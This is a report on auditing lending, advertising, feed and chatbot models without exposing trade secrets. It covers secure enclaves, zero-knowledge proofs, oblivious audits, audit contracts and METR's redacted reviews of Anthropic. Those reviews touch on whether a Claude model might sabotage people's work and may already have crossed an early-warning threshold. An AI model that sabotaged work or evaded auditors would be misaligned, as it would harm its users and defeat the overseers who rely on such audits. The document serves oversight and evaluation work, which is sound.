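Lenders still face some legal pressure. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, Steptoe expects it to come from states and private lawsuits, and cites a settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender whose AI models could have led to worse outcomes for Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Upstart says on its *Fair lending* web page that it still tests for proxies and searches for less discriminatory models. It shares the results with its lending partners, but no outside monitor has checked them for the public since 2024.

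Guidehouse saw much less of Meta's system than Relman Colfax saw of Upstart's, yet the settlement changed how Meta delivered real ads. Meta had a court judgment against it and a numerical target to meet, so it could not reject the standard after seeing the results, as Upstart had. The main weakness was that the parties had agreed to count ad views instead of people, and deeper access for Guidehouse would not have fixed that.

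In the Dutch case, the group totals from the statistics office mattered more than access to the model. Journalists' reporting had raised suspicions of a disparity, which the totals confirmed and measured. The government could act on this finding without negotiating with a company because it controlled both the scoring rule and the money.

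## Testing a model without taking possession of it

Upstart's monitor had to work partly with an imitation of the lending model, and Meta's reviewer partly with artificial data. An auditor can often work more directly with the real model or records without being able to take them away. The table lists four ways to do this, from the simplest to the most demanding.

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Main cost |
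|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work on company premises | Whatever the company opens up | The company, to show the real system | Travel, staff time and legal agreements |
| Interface that runs approved analyses | Results, plus invented data for writing code | The company, to load complete and true records | Setting up the server and reviewing each request |
| Secure enclave | Results that both sides agreed to release | The chip makers and the software in the enclave | Agreeing on the code, and extra computing on some hardware |
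| Zero-knowledge proof | A result and a proof of it | The mathematics, and whoever supplied the data | Heavy computing and specialist engineering |

### Supervised work on company premises

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sits at a company computer, works on the real system and leaves with only the results that the company has cleared. This arrangement suits almost any test, including reading a feed's ranking code or retraining a loan model without postcode. It is also the best way to follow up on an unexpected finding, because the auditor can open another file or question the engineer who wrote it.

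The drawbacks are mostly practical. The UK government's *OpenMined*, a case study of a nonprofit that develops privacy software, notes that on-site work limits who can audit and when, and makes the auditor depend on the owner's rules and computers. Handing over a copy of the model avoids this, but the auditor then needs a lot of computing power, and an update to the production model may make the copy outdated. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that researchers often have to accept legal liability for the data and that others can't easily replicate their studies. OpenMined has a reason to stress these problems because it promotes an alternative, but Upstart's monitor also found that working within a company's safeguards was slow.

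### An interface that runs approved analyses

OpenMined's alternative is a program called PySyft. The company loads its records onto a server it controls and gives the auditor invented records with the same structure. The auditor writes code using the invented records and submits it with an explanation. If the company's staff approve, the code runs on the real records and the auditor receives only the results.

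LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform, tried this in 2023 for the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed to fight extremist content online after the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand. Four outside researchers sent queries to both platforms. LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, whose software the researchers used to protect users' privacy.

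The researchers found that 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. They also compared how sexually suggestive Dailymotion's videos were with how strongly the algorithm recommended them. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

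These findings describe deployed systems, but the choice of records limited what the researchers could study. A log that holds only the top post from each session can't show whether someone saw 20 similar posts in a row. An auditor investigating repetition would need every post in order, linked to the same user over days or weeks.

LinkedIn also required differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Each question uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget", and a smaller share makes the answer noisier. If an auditor divides a budget of 1 equally among ten counts, and each person appears in the data once, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count. Noise of that size is trivial in 70 million rows, but if a bank approved 90 of its 200 minority applicants, it would shift the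 approval rate by 7 percentage points, about half the gap in the earlier example. An auditor of a small lender should therefore settle the budget before agreeing to the interface.

The bigger weakness is that the companies could refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. They also list protections that could be added later, such as checks that a company has not deleted part of its logs or swapped the audited model for another. The UK government's case study goes too far when it concludes, from two companies that volunteered, that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight.

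The cost of such an interface is hard to estimate. Microsoft pledged $500,000 to the Christchurch Call research, according to OpenMined, but much of that effort went into a first version that later audits can reuse. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* proposes going beyond logs by giving auditors limited access to a platform's relevance estimators, the models that predict how relevant each item is to a user. Auditors could then test the estimators on users and posts that aren't in the logs.

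### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment where code can run on one party's secret data without the other party reading it. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can check that fingerprint against the software they expected. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the person checking sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

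An auditor and a company can use an enclave to test a model while keeping the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the company. They agree on the code, one of them starts the enclave, and both check the fingerprint. The company then uploads its model and the auditor uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the code, outputs the agreed results, and shuts down. This lets the auditor use a held-back test set.

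*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used public stand-ins, testing GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, and they might need far longer with real secrets at stake.

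In August 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenMined and several evaluators used real confidential material in two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's replies.

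Both sides may also want to keep parts of their code secret, but hidden code could send the other side's data out of the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a scheme in which the hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

They say that breaking the guarantees would require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to collude. In this pilot, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the cloud provider also owned the model. The evaluators therefore relied on the chip makers, and on the software having no exploitable flaw, to keep their questions from Google. A provider with no stake in the result would have been a better choice.

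The computing overhead depends heavily on the hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for the NVIDIA H100, the processor they used. An earlier prototype that ran on ordinary processors had a much higher overhead. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

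| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, according to the paper's summary, and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor, according to the paper's prices. The summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor, both without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable graphics processor to reduce the overhead to about five times.

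They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. An auditor who tests a compressed model is testing a different model from the one people use. Newer hardware makes this less of a problem for small models, but a model that needs many processors is still harder to fit.

An enclave can run most tests that need many queries, including SHAP, paired prompts and hidden evaluation sets. It could also combine confidential data from several parties. For example, a bank could upload its loan decisions, a statistics office could upload the applicants' ethnicity, and the enclave would release only the approval rates for each ethnic group. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain for white-box tests. The design would let an auditor record a model's internal activations while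 controlling what leaves the enclave.

Researchers have broken some enclaves, and a flaw could expose both sides' secrets. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which result to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it puts the secrets at greater risk because a flaw in any one machine would expose them.

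### Proving a fairness measure

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else about the hidden data. To make one, the company's software translates a calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement as

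C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x is the public input, w is the secret and y is the public result. The proof convinces the auditor that the company knows some w that makes the equation true. For a bank, w could be the model's weights and the applicants' records, and y the approval gap.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. The bank commits to its model by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't change them later without detection.
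2. The auditor fixes the measure, the largest acceptable gap and the data. To stop the bank from choosing favourable applicants, the auditor supplies a random number that determines which records go into the sample.
3. The bank runs the committed model on those records, calculates the gap and produces the proof.
4. The auditor checks the proof with a short calculation, without seeing the weights or the records.

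The order matters. A bank that knew the sample before committing could adjust the model to do well on it.

Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, tested much of this procedure on public records of US mortgage applications from 2022. The name refers to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models. The researchers trained a simple model to predict approval from income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to the property's value. They measured the gap in predicted approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants.

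The researchers first tried to add up the results for all applicants in one circuit. This failed because circuits work with rounded numbers of limited size. With 8,192 applicants, the figures were off by 98%. So they split a sample of 32,768 applicants into 32 batches of 1,024. For each batch, the software proved how many applicants in each group the model approved, and they added up the counts afterwards.

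All 32 proofs passed verification. Producing them took about two minutes, at 3.7 to 4.0 seconds each, and checking them all took less than two seconds. The gap was 0.0624, compared with 0.0653 for all 102,477 applicants the researchers had held back from training. The difference of 0.0029 is about what sampling would produce. A supervisor with a limit of 0.05, the example Uddin and colleagues use, would have had reason to investigate this model.

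The study left several protections against a dishonest bank unbuilt.

| Part of the procedure | What the researchers ran | What they only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | The approval gap, and how well predicted probabilities match outcomes | Others, such as resistance to small changes in the inputs and drift over time |
| Tying the proof to the model | A check that rejected a proof made with a retrained model | A separate commitment to the weights |
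| Choosing the sample | A fixed, published number | A fresh number from a public source of randomness |
| Securing the data | Their own copy of public records | A commitment to the whole pool of records, and a proof that the sample came from it |

The missing protections for the data matter most. Without a commitment to the whole pool, a bank could remove unfavorable records before the auditor's random number arrived, and the sampling would still look fair. Uddin and colleagues suggest tying the pool to reports that banks already have to file, which would make later changes easier to spot.

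The version they ran also reveals more than they assume in their analysis of leaks. They calculate that each proof reveals at most one bit of information, pass or fail, but the software also published the approval counts for all 32 batches, which reveal the size of the gap. This may suit a regulator who wants to track the gap over time, but a bank should know about it before agreeing.

### What a valid proof leaves open

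A proof can confirm that a company did a calculation correctly even if the data were wrong for the purpose. In an earlier test, Uddin and colleagues proved a gap of 0.146 among 1,024 applicants, but the gap among all held-back applicants was 0.091. They attribute the error to chance variation in a small sample, which a proof doesn't reduce. Even a large random sample of past applicants leaves out people the bank's advertising never reached.

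Data cleaning can also change the result. One of the 32 batches at first failed because an applicant's loan was recorded as absurdly large relative to the property's value, probably because someone had entered a code for missing data. The researchers then capped extreme values in all four inputs, which fixed the failure but also lowered the gap for all held-back applicants from 0.091 to 0.065. They attribute the drop to the one faulty record, but a single applicant among 102,477 could hardly move the average that far, so capping other values probably caused most of the drop. A bank could have proved either figure, and the auditor would have had to decide which was right.

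The auditor must also choose a measure that fits the complaint, because a proof about approval rates doesn't show how often the bank refuses good borrowers. The committed model may also differ from the one that serves customers. The auditor can look for a mismatch by having the bank rescore recent applications, as when running SHAP. Schnabl and colleagues propose a more thorough check, which would require the company to run the deployed model in an enclave too. Each user would then receive a signed statement that the reply came from the audited model.

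A certificate can mislead if any of these assumptions fails, even when the proof is sound. It should therefore list the data, measure, cleaning rules and model version, along with how the auditor checked what customers receive.

### Proofs for larger models

The mortgage model has only four inputs, whereas a neural network may have millions of weights, and its circuit has to include every multiplication that uses them. The network also contains steps other than addition and multiplication, which the software has to handle with lookup tables. Uddin and colleagues expect a model with 16 to 20 inputs to need only a few times as much computation, but they have not tested this. Their software also could not handle the tree-based models that many lenders use.

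Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a system that organises proofs for auditors, and tested it on simple models and on increasingly large versions of MobileNet-v2, an image-recognition network. The organising software added a stable overhead that became negligible as the circuits grew more complex, so the main obstacle to auditing large models is the proof itself. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make sense for on-demand audits, where an auditor wants strong evidence about a specific calculation, and that methods that need less computation are often enough elsewhere.

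Proving only a random sample of decisions takes less computation than proving all of them. Suppose a lender makes a million decisions a year, secretly uses a different model for 10,000 of them, and has to prove one decision in every 1,000, chosen at random afterwards. The audit would almost certainly catch the lender. If the lender used the other model for only 100 decisions, it would escape detection about 90% of the time.

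Another shortcut is to use the model's weights and summary statistics to prove a limit on the gap, without running the model on each applicant. Uddin and colleagues note that the FairZK system does this for models with tens of millions of parameters. This works for some group averages, but not for measures that depend on how individual predictions turned out.

Enclaves are the more practical choice for large language models today. Uddin and colleagues accept that enclaves are faster and easier to set up, but prefer proofs because they don't require trust in a chip maker. That is a good reason for a regulator to consider proofs for a simple credit model, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot, which would need a proof for every word of a long conversation.

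### Hiding the auditor's questions

A company may treat an auditor's queries differently from its customers'. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta monitored the terms that Japanese regulators searched for when investigating scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. As a result, scam ads appeared rarer in the library than among the ads people saw.

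A few false answers can change an audit's result. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in a test of 400 cases from two groups, split evenly between them, a company could hide one percentage point of the gap in approval rates by changing two answers. If the auditor secretly knew the true answers to 20 of the 400 cases, it would have only about a 10% chance of catching a change.

Godinot and colleagues' protocol requires the company to answer many more cases than the auditor will check. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to read a selection of the answers without the company learning which ones. Godinot and colleagues prove that a company trying to hide the same unfairness would have to falsify substantially more answers than if it knew the selection, which makes detection more likely. For example, if a tenth of the answers were false, an auditor who knew whether 20 of the answers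 were true would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false answer.

The protocol needs little extra computing and no change to the model, so a regulator could use it with black-box access. It doesn't prevent false answers, though, and it works only if the auditor has some true answers that the company can't recognise. The auditor could collect these by applying as an ordinary customer.

### Why engagement is harder to certify

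A loan model makes each decision from a single application, so the bank can put the applications in a fixed table and rerun the model on them. Counting the decisions then gives the approval gap. An auditor can't do the same with a feed, because what teenagers watch tonight changes what the feed shows them tomorrow, and a different feed would have produced a different log of their behaviour.

A platform could still prove some facts about its feed. It could commit to a complete log and prove that no user saw more than five body-image videos in a row, or that such videos made up less than 5% of anyone's feed. It could also prove which weights its ranking formula used. But someone first has to label the videos, and none of these proofs would show whether the feed left users better off.

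A proof can confirm that a company averaged its wellbeing surveys correctly, but not that users answered honestly or that the unhappiest had not already left. Measuring wellbeing also takes time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and submit to independent audits. A platform will update its model many times in a year, so the experiment tests a series of designs and can't certify any one version.

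An interface for approved analyses could still make the experiment more trustworthy. The auditor could supply the random number used to assign users to groups, and both sides could settle the wellbeing questions and the analysis before the experiment starts. The approved code would then compare the groups, including how many people dropped out of each, without showing the auditor any individual's record. The company would be less able to choose a group or outcome that favors it, although it would still have to agree to run the experiment.

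Chatbots are somewhat easier to test this way, because an auditor can load a second model into an enclave to play the user and hold long conversations. But the enclave has to contain the app's hidden instructions, filters and memory as well as the model, given how much ChatGPT's behaviour differed between its website and the API. Even with a complete copy of the app, the auditor can't measure its effect on wellbeing, because the user is simulated.

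Jonathan Stray, who led the experiment that rearranged feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, told AlgorithmWatch that audits done in collaboration with the platform would be the most reliable (*How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*). He added that even with full access, "it's not yet clear exactly how an audit would work".

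## Protecting trade secrets through law, contract and the form of the report

An enclave can stop an auditor from copying a model, but it doesn't determine whether the company may refuse access or what the auditor may publish. The law covers only part of this, so the audit contract and the form of the report have to cover the rest.

### What counts as a trade secret

In the EU, information qualifies as a trade secret if people in the relevant field don't generally know it and can't readily get it, it has commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes this test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on credit scoring. The US test, in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is nearly the same. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have actual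 or potential economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

Both systems generally allow reverse engineering, so an auditor who infers part of a scoring rule from a public application form usually has not taken a secret unlawfully. That may change if the auditor accepted terms that forbid such testing or scraped data on a huge scale.

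| Material | Case for calling it a trade secret | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong, because a rival who copied them could run the product | Fails if the company has released the weights |
| Training data | Good for a bank's own repayment records, and for the way a company selected and cleaned public data | Anyone can collect the public items |
| List of inputs | Good for unusual inputs | Rivals know that lenders use income and debts, and US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons |
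| Ranking objective | Good for the exact weights | The DSA makes platforms state the main parameters of their recommenders |
| Results of internal experiments | Good if they show rivals which designs work | Doubtful if secrecy only avoids embarrassment |

The last row matters most for an audit of wellbeing. If a platform's experiment shows that autoplay keeps teenagers up at night, publishing the result would tell parents and regulators a lot and might give rivals little they could use. A court could still find that the result has commercial value. Even then, EU law protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest. US law is narrower and mainly gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

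A company can show an auditor a trade secret without losing legal protection for it. Protection depends partly on whether people in the field generally know the information, and sharing it with a few analysts who have promised confidentiality doesn't make it generally known. The promise also helps the company show that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret. A company that hands over the same file without any duty of confidence risks losing protection, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Leaks remain a practical risk even with a confidentiality agreement, because damages awarded by a court don't remove the information from rivals' knowledge.

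### Access under the DSA and the AI Act

The DSA requires large platforms to give their annual auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and to answer their questions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), this can include algorithms, testing environments, personal data and interviews with staff, and auditors can ask for more at any time. Auditors owe the platform confidentiality even after the audit ends, but this duty must not hinder the audit.

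The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may first remove confidential information, as well as anything that would weaken the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users. The platform can therefore withhold a finding from the public for a while, but the Commission and the national regulator, which can fine it, receive the complete report and the platform's reasons for the removals.

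Since 29 October 2025, independent researchers have also been able to ask a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data to study risks such as harm to mental health. They must meet conditions on independence, funding and data security. A psychologist might request the results of experiments on teenagers' feeds, for example. The platform has 15 days to object that access would expose trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides. According to the DSA's recitals, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs.

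These rules don't cover banks, but the EU's AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 78 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires regulators and the bodies that certify some AI systems to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Under another article, a regulator can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that tests based on data and documents are not enough.

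The Act's main duties for credit models were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Article 78 doesn't govern an auditor the bank hires privately, so that auditor's duties have to come from the contract.

### The right to an explanation

The *Dun & Bradstreet* case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. When she asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet said little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it did disclose suggested that she was creditworthy.

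An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored needed the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not go that far. It held that people have a right to understand the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Disclosing a complex formula would not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand it. Telling an applicant how much different data would have changed the result may be enough. A bank could comply by explaining that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €4,000 more, without revealing how much weight it gives to income.

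The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when access would compromise a trade secret. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, the ruling is likely to raise further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and to increase regulators' workload.

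The judgment gives rights to applicants, not auditors. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have helped still can't tell that the bank approves minority applicants at three-quarters of the majority's rate. But the court's method also suits an audit, because a neutral body sees the secret and decides what others need to know.

### Secrets in court

A US federal judge can issue a protective order, which forbids the disclosure of a trade secret or limits it to certain people. Such an order can stop the claimant from seeing the evidence, and often restricts documents to "attorneys' eyes only". It may also let an expert read source code on a computer without an internet connection. EU law has similar protections for lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, but at least one person from each side, as well as its lawyers, must be able to see the evidence.

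A protective order also helps only those who get far enough in a lawsuit to demand documents, and courts don't always see the need for one. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing him. He argued that he couldn't check his score's accuracy because the tool's maker kept the weighting of its inputs secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, partly because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. Those checks might reveal a wrong conviction date but not a faulty weight. The court required that judges receive a warning about the secrecy, but the warning gave nobody a way to test the tool. A protective order could have let a defence expert examine the weights without publishing them.

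In 2017, a federal court in Houston was more sympathetic to teachers who could lose their jobs over scores from a secret formula. It let their claim go to trial, reasoning that if a public agency's use of a secret algorithm denies people a fair process, the remedy is to stop using it that way, without disclosing the secret. A public agency can avoid the problem by refusing to buy a model that nobody is allowed to audit.

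### The contract, clause by clause

The first clause of the audit contract should set the scope by naming the model version, the dates, the claims to be tested, and the data and systems the auditor may use. It should also let the auditor follow up on unexpected findings, or the bank could confine the audit to tests it knows it will pass. The European Commission bars platforms from using contract terms to influence an auditor's methods or conclusions, and requires the audit report to include the written agreement as an annex. No such rule binds the bank, so its auditor should ask for both terms.

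The next item is a list of the staff who may see each kind of material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only a small group inside the organisation may see (METR, 2026). For the bank, two analysts might see applicants' records, and only one of them might see the code. The bank may reasonably ask that these analysts not join a rival lender's modelling team for a year. It should have to give a reason for vetoing a replacement, since it could otherwise use the veto to exclude a good analyst.

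The conflict-of-interest clause should cover subcontractors as well as the auditor. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own equity in the AI company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The European Commission tells platforms to avoid auditors who also sell them consultancy, training or software related to the matters under audit. Even an occasional test of a moderation system for the platform's internal use counts as a service that could compromise the auditor.

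How long the auditor should keep its files is harder to settle. A company wants the auditor to delete everything immediately, but then nobody can check the work if someone disputes the result. One compromise is for the auditor to delete copied records within 30 days and leave the encrypted working papers with a third party for several years. The third party would release them only to a regulator or a court.

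The security clause should set minimum protections and a deadline for reporting breaches, because an auditor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. The technical methods in the previous section reduce the danger by limiting how much secret information the auditor holds.

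Before publication, the company needs a chance to check the draft for secrets. The contract should limit this review to marking particular passages and giving a reason for each. The company may also correct factual errors but not rewrite the findings.

This check needs a time limit, such as 20 working days, after which silence counts as consent. If the two sides disagree about a passage, a neutral lawyer could decide within another ten working days. Without a limit, a bank could keep reviewing the draft until it had replaced the model, then dismiss the audit as out of date.

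Finally, the auditor needs a contractual right to publish its conclusion, because otherwise a company that dislikes the result can suppress it. The auditor also needs the right to disclose that the company removed something and to explain how the missing material affects the conclusion. The contract should also leave the auditor free to report suspected illegality to a regulator.

### A report in layers

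The auditor can then write different versions of the report for different readers. In the earlier loan example, the bank approved 60% of majority applicants and 45% of minority applicants. A model without postcode did almost as well, with a smaller gap in approval rates.

| Part of the report | Everyone sees | The regulator also sees | Only the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The minority approval rate should be at least 80% of the majority's | Thresholds for each proxy test | – |
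| Access | The auditor ran the deployed model and had all decisions from a stated period | Which systems and files the auditor examined | The code |
| Sample | 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from the minority | How the auditor established ethnicity | Individual records |
| Result | The ratio is 0.75, chance is an unlikely explanation, and a fairer model of similar accuracy exists | Input names, test results, and the fairer model's ratio of 0.86 | The weights of both models |
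| Limits | The audit doesn't cover people who never applied | Error rates in the ethnicity data, and tests that failed to run | Analysts' notes |

Publishing the ratio of two groups' approval rates, rather than the rates themselves, shows the public how large the gap is without revealing how strict the bank is, which rivals might want to know. The public reports on Upstart's model included neither the ratio nor the rates.

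Whether to publish an input's name depends on the input. In this case the residents' group complained about postcodes, so a public version that mentions only "one input" would not answer the complaint. Naming postcodes would also reveal little, since few people would be surprised that a lender uses them. Unusual inputs that the bank discovered at its own expense deserve to have their names protected.

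The public version should mark every removal and give its type. It can also include a digital fingerprint of the regulator's version, so that neither the bank nor the auditor can later change that version undetected.

### Copying, gaming and hidden faults

Companies have good reasons to worry about copying. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, accepts that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse, and concludes that companies need to vet researchers and to limit and monitor their access. This supports keeping weights, code and training methods from the public, but not hiding an approval ratio, because no rival could rebuild a model from one.

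Companies also fear that people will game a system they understand. The risk depends on how easily people can change the inputs the system uses. A borrower can't easily fake ten years in the same job, but a spammer who knows that a feed favors posts with many replies can write posts to provoke them. X has still published some of its ranking weights, so at least one large platform has accepted the risk.

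Critics reply that secrecy lets companies choose what outsiders learn. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes a decade of voluntary reports in which platforms published favourable statistics without context, and outsiders could not verify them. Redactions could be just as selective. A bank that publishes its approval ratio in the years it passes might call the figure a trade secret in a year it fails. The contract can prevent this if it specifies, before anyone knows the results, which figures will be published.

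### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how redaction works in practice. The reviews cover the risks of advanced AI and the speed of AI research, not engagement or discrimination, but METR also had to draw public conclusions from private evidence.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It asked what kind of material was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the removals struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report.

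Anthropic had labelled four of the redacted passages as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It judged that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

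These four questions would also work for the bank. If it wanted to remove the 0.75 ratio as commercially sensitive, that description might be accurate, but the removal would fail the questions about balance and importance because the ratio is the main finding.

In the March review, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of its private answers led METR to soften or drop a criticism. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why the new model refused fewer AI safety research tasks than earlier models, but dropped the criticism after Anthropic explained the reason privately. METR marked such cases, so readers know that a private answer changed its view, but they can't judge whether the answer was good.

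The terms of publication changed during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers see only the reviews that are published, so they may never learn of one that a company vetoed.

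Anthropic could redact non-public information from a larger study published on 5 November, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

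According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could examine only some of the support, such as a benchmark index that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Much of the remaining evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers could not weigh for themselves.

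This falls short of a standard that Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, proposed six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts some redaction of intellectual property, but argues that readers should only have to trust an evaluator not to lie, without also relying on its judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. In November, readers had to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. The study was still far more useful than a verdict alone, because METR told readers where they were relying on its judgement.

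An evaluator who sees both versions of a document can also catch differences that have little to do with trade secrets. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and disclosing that uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. METR's published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about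 its early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

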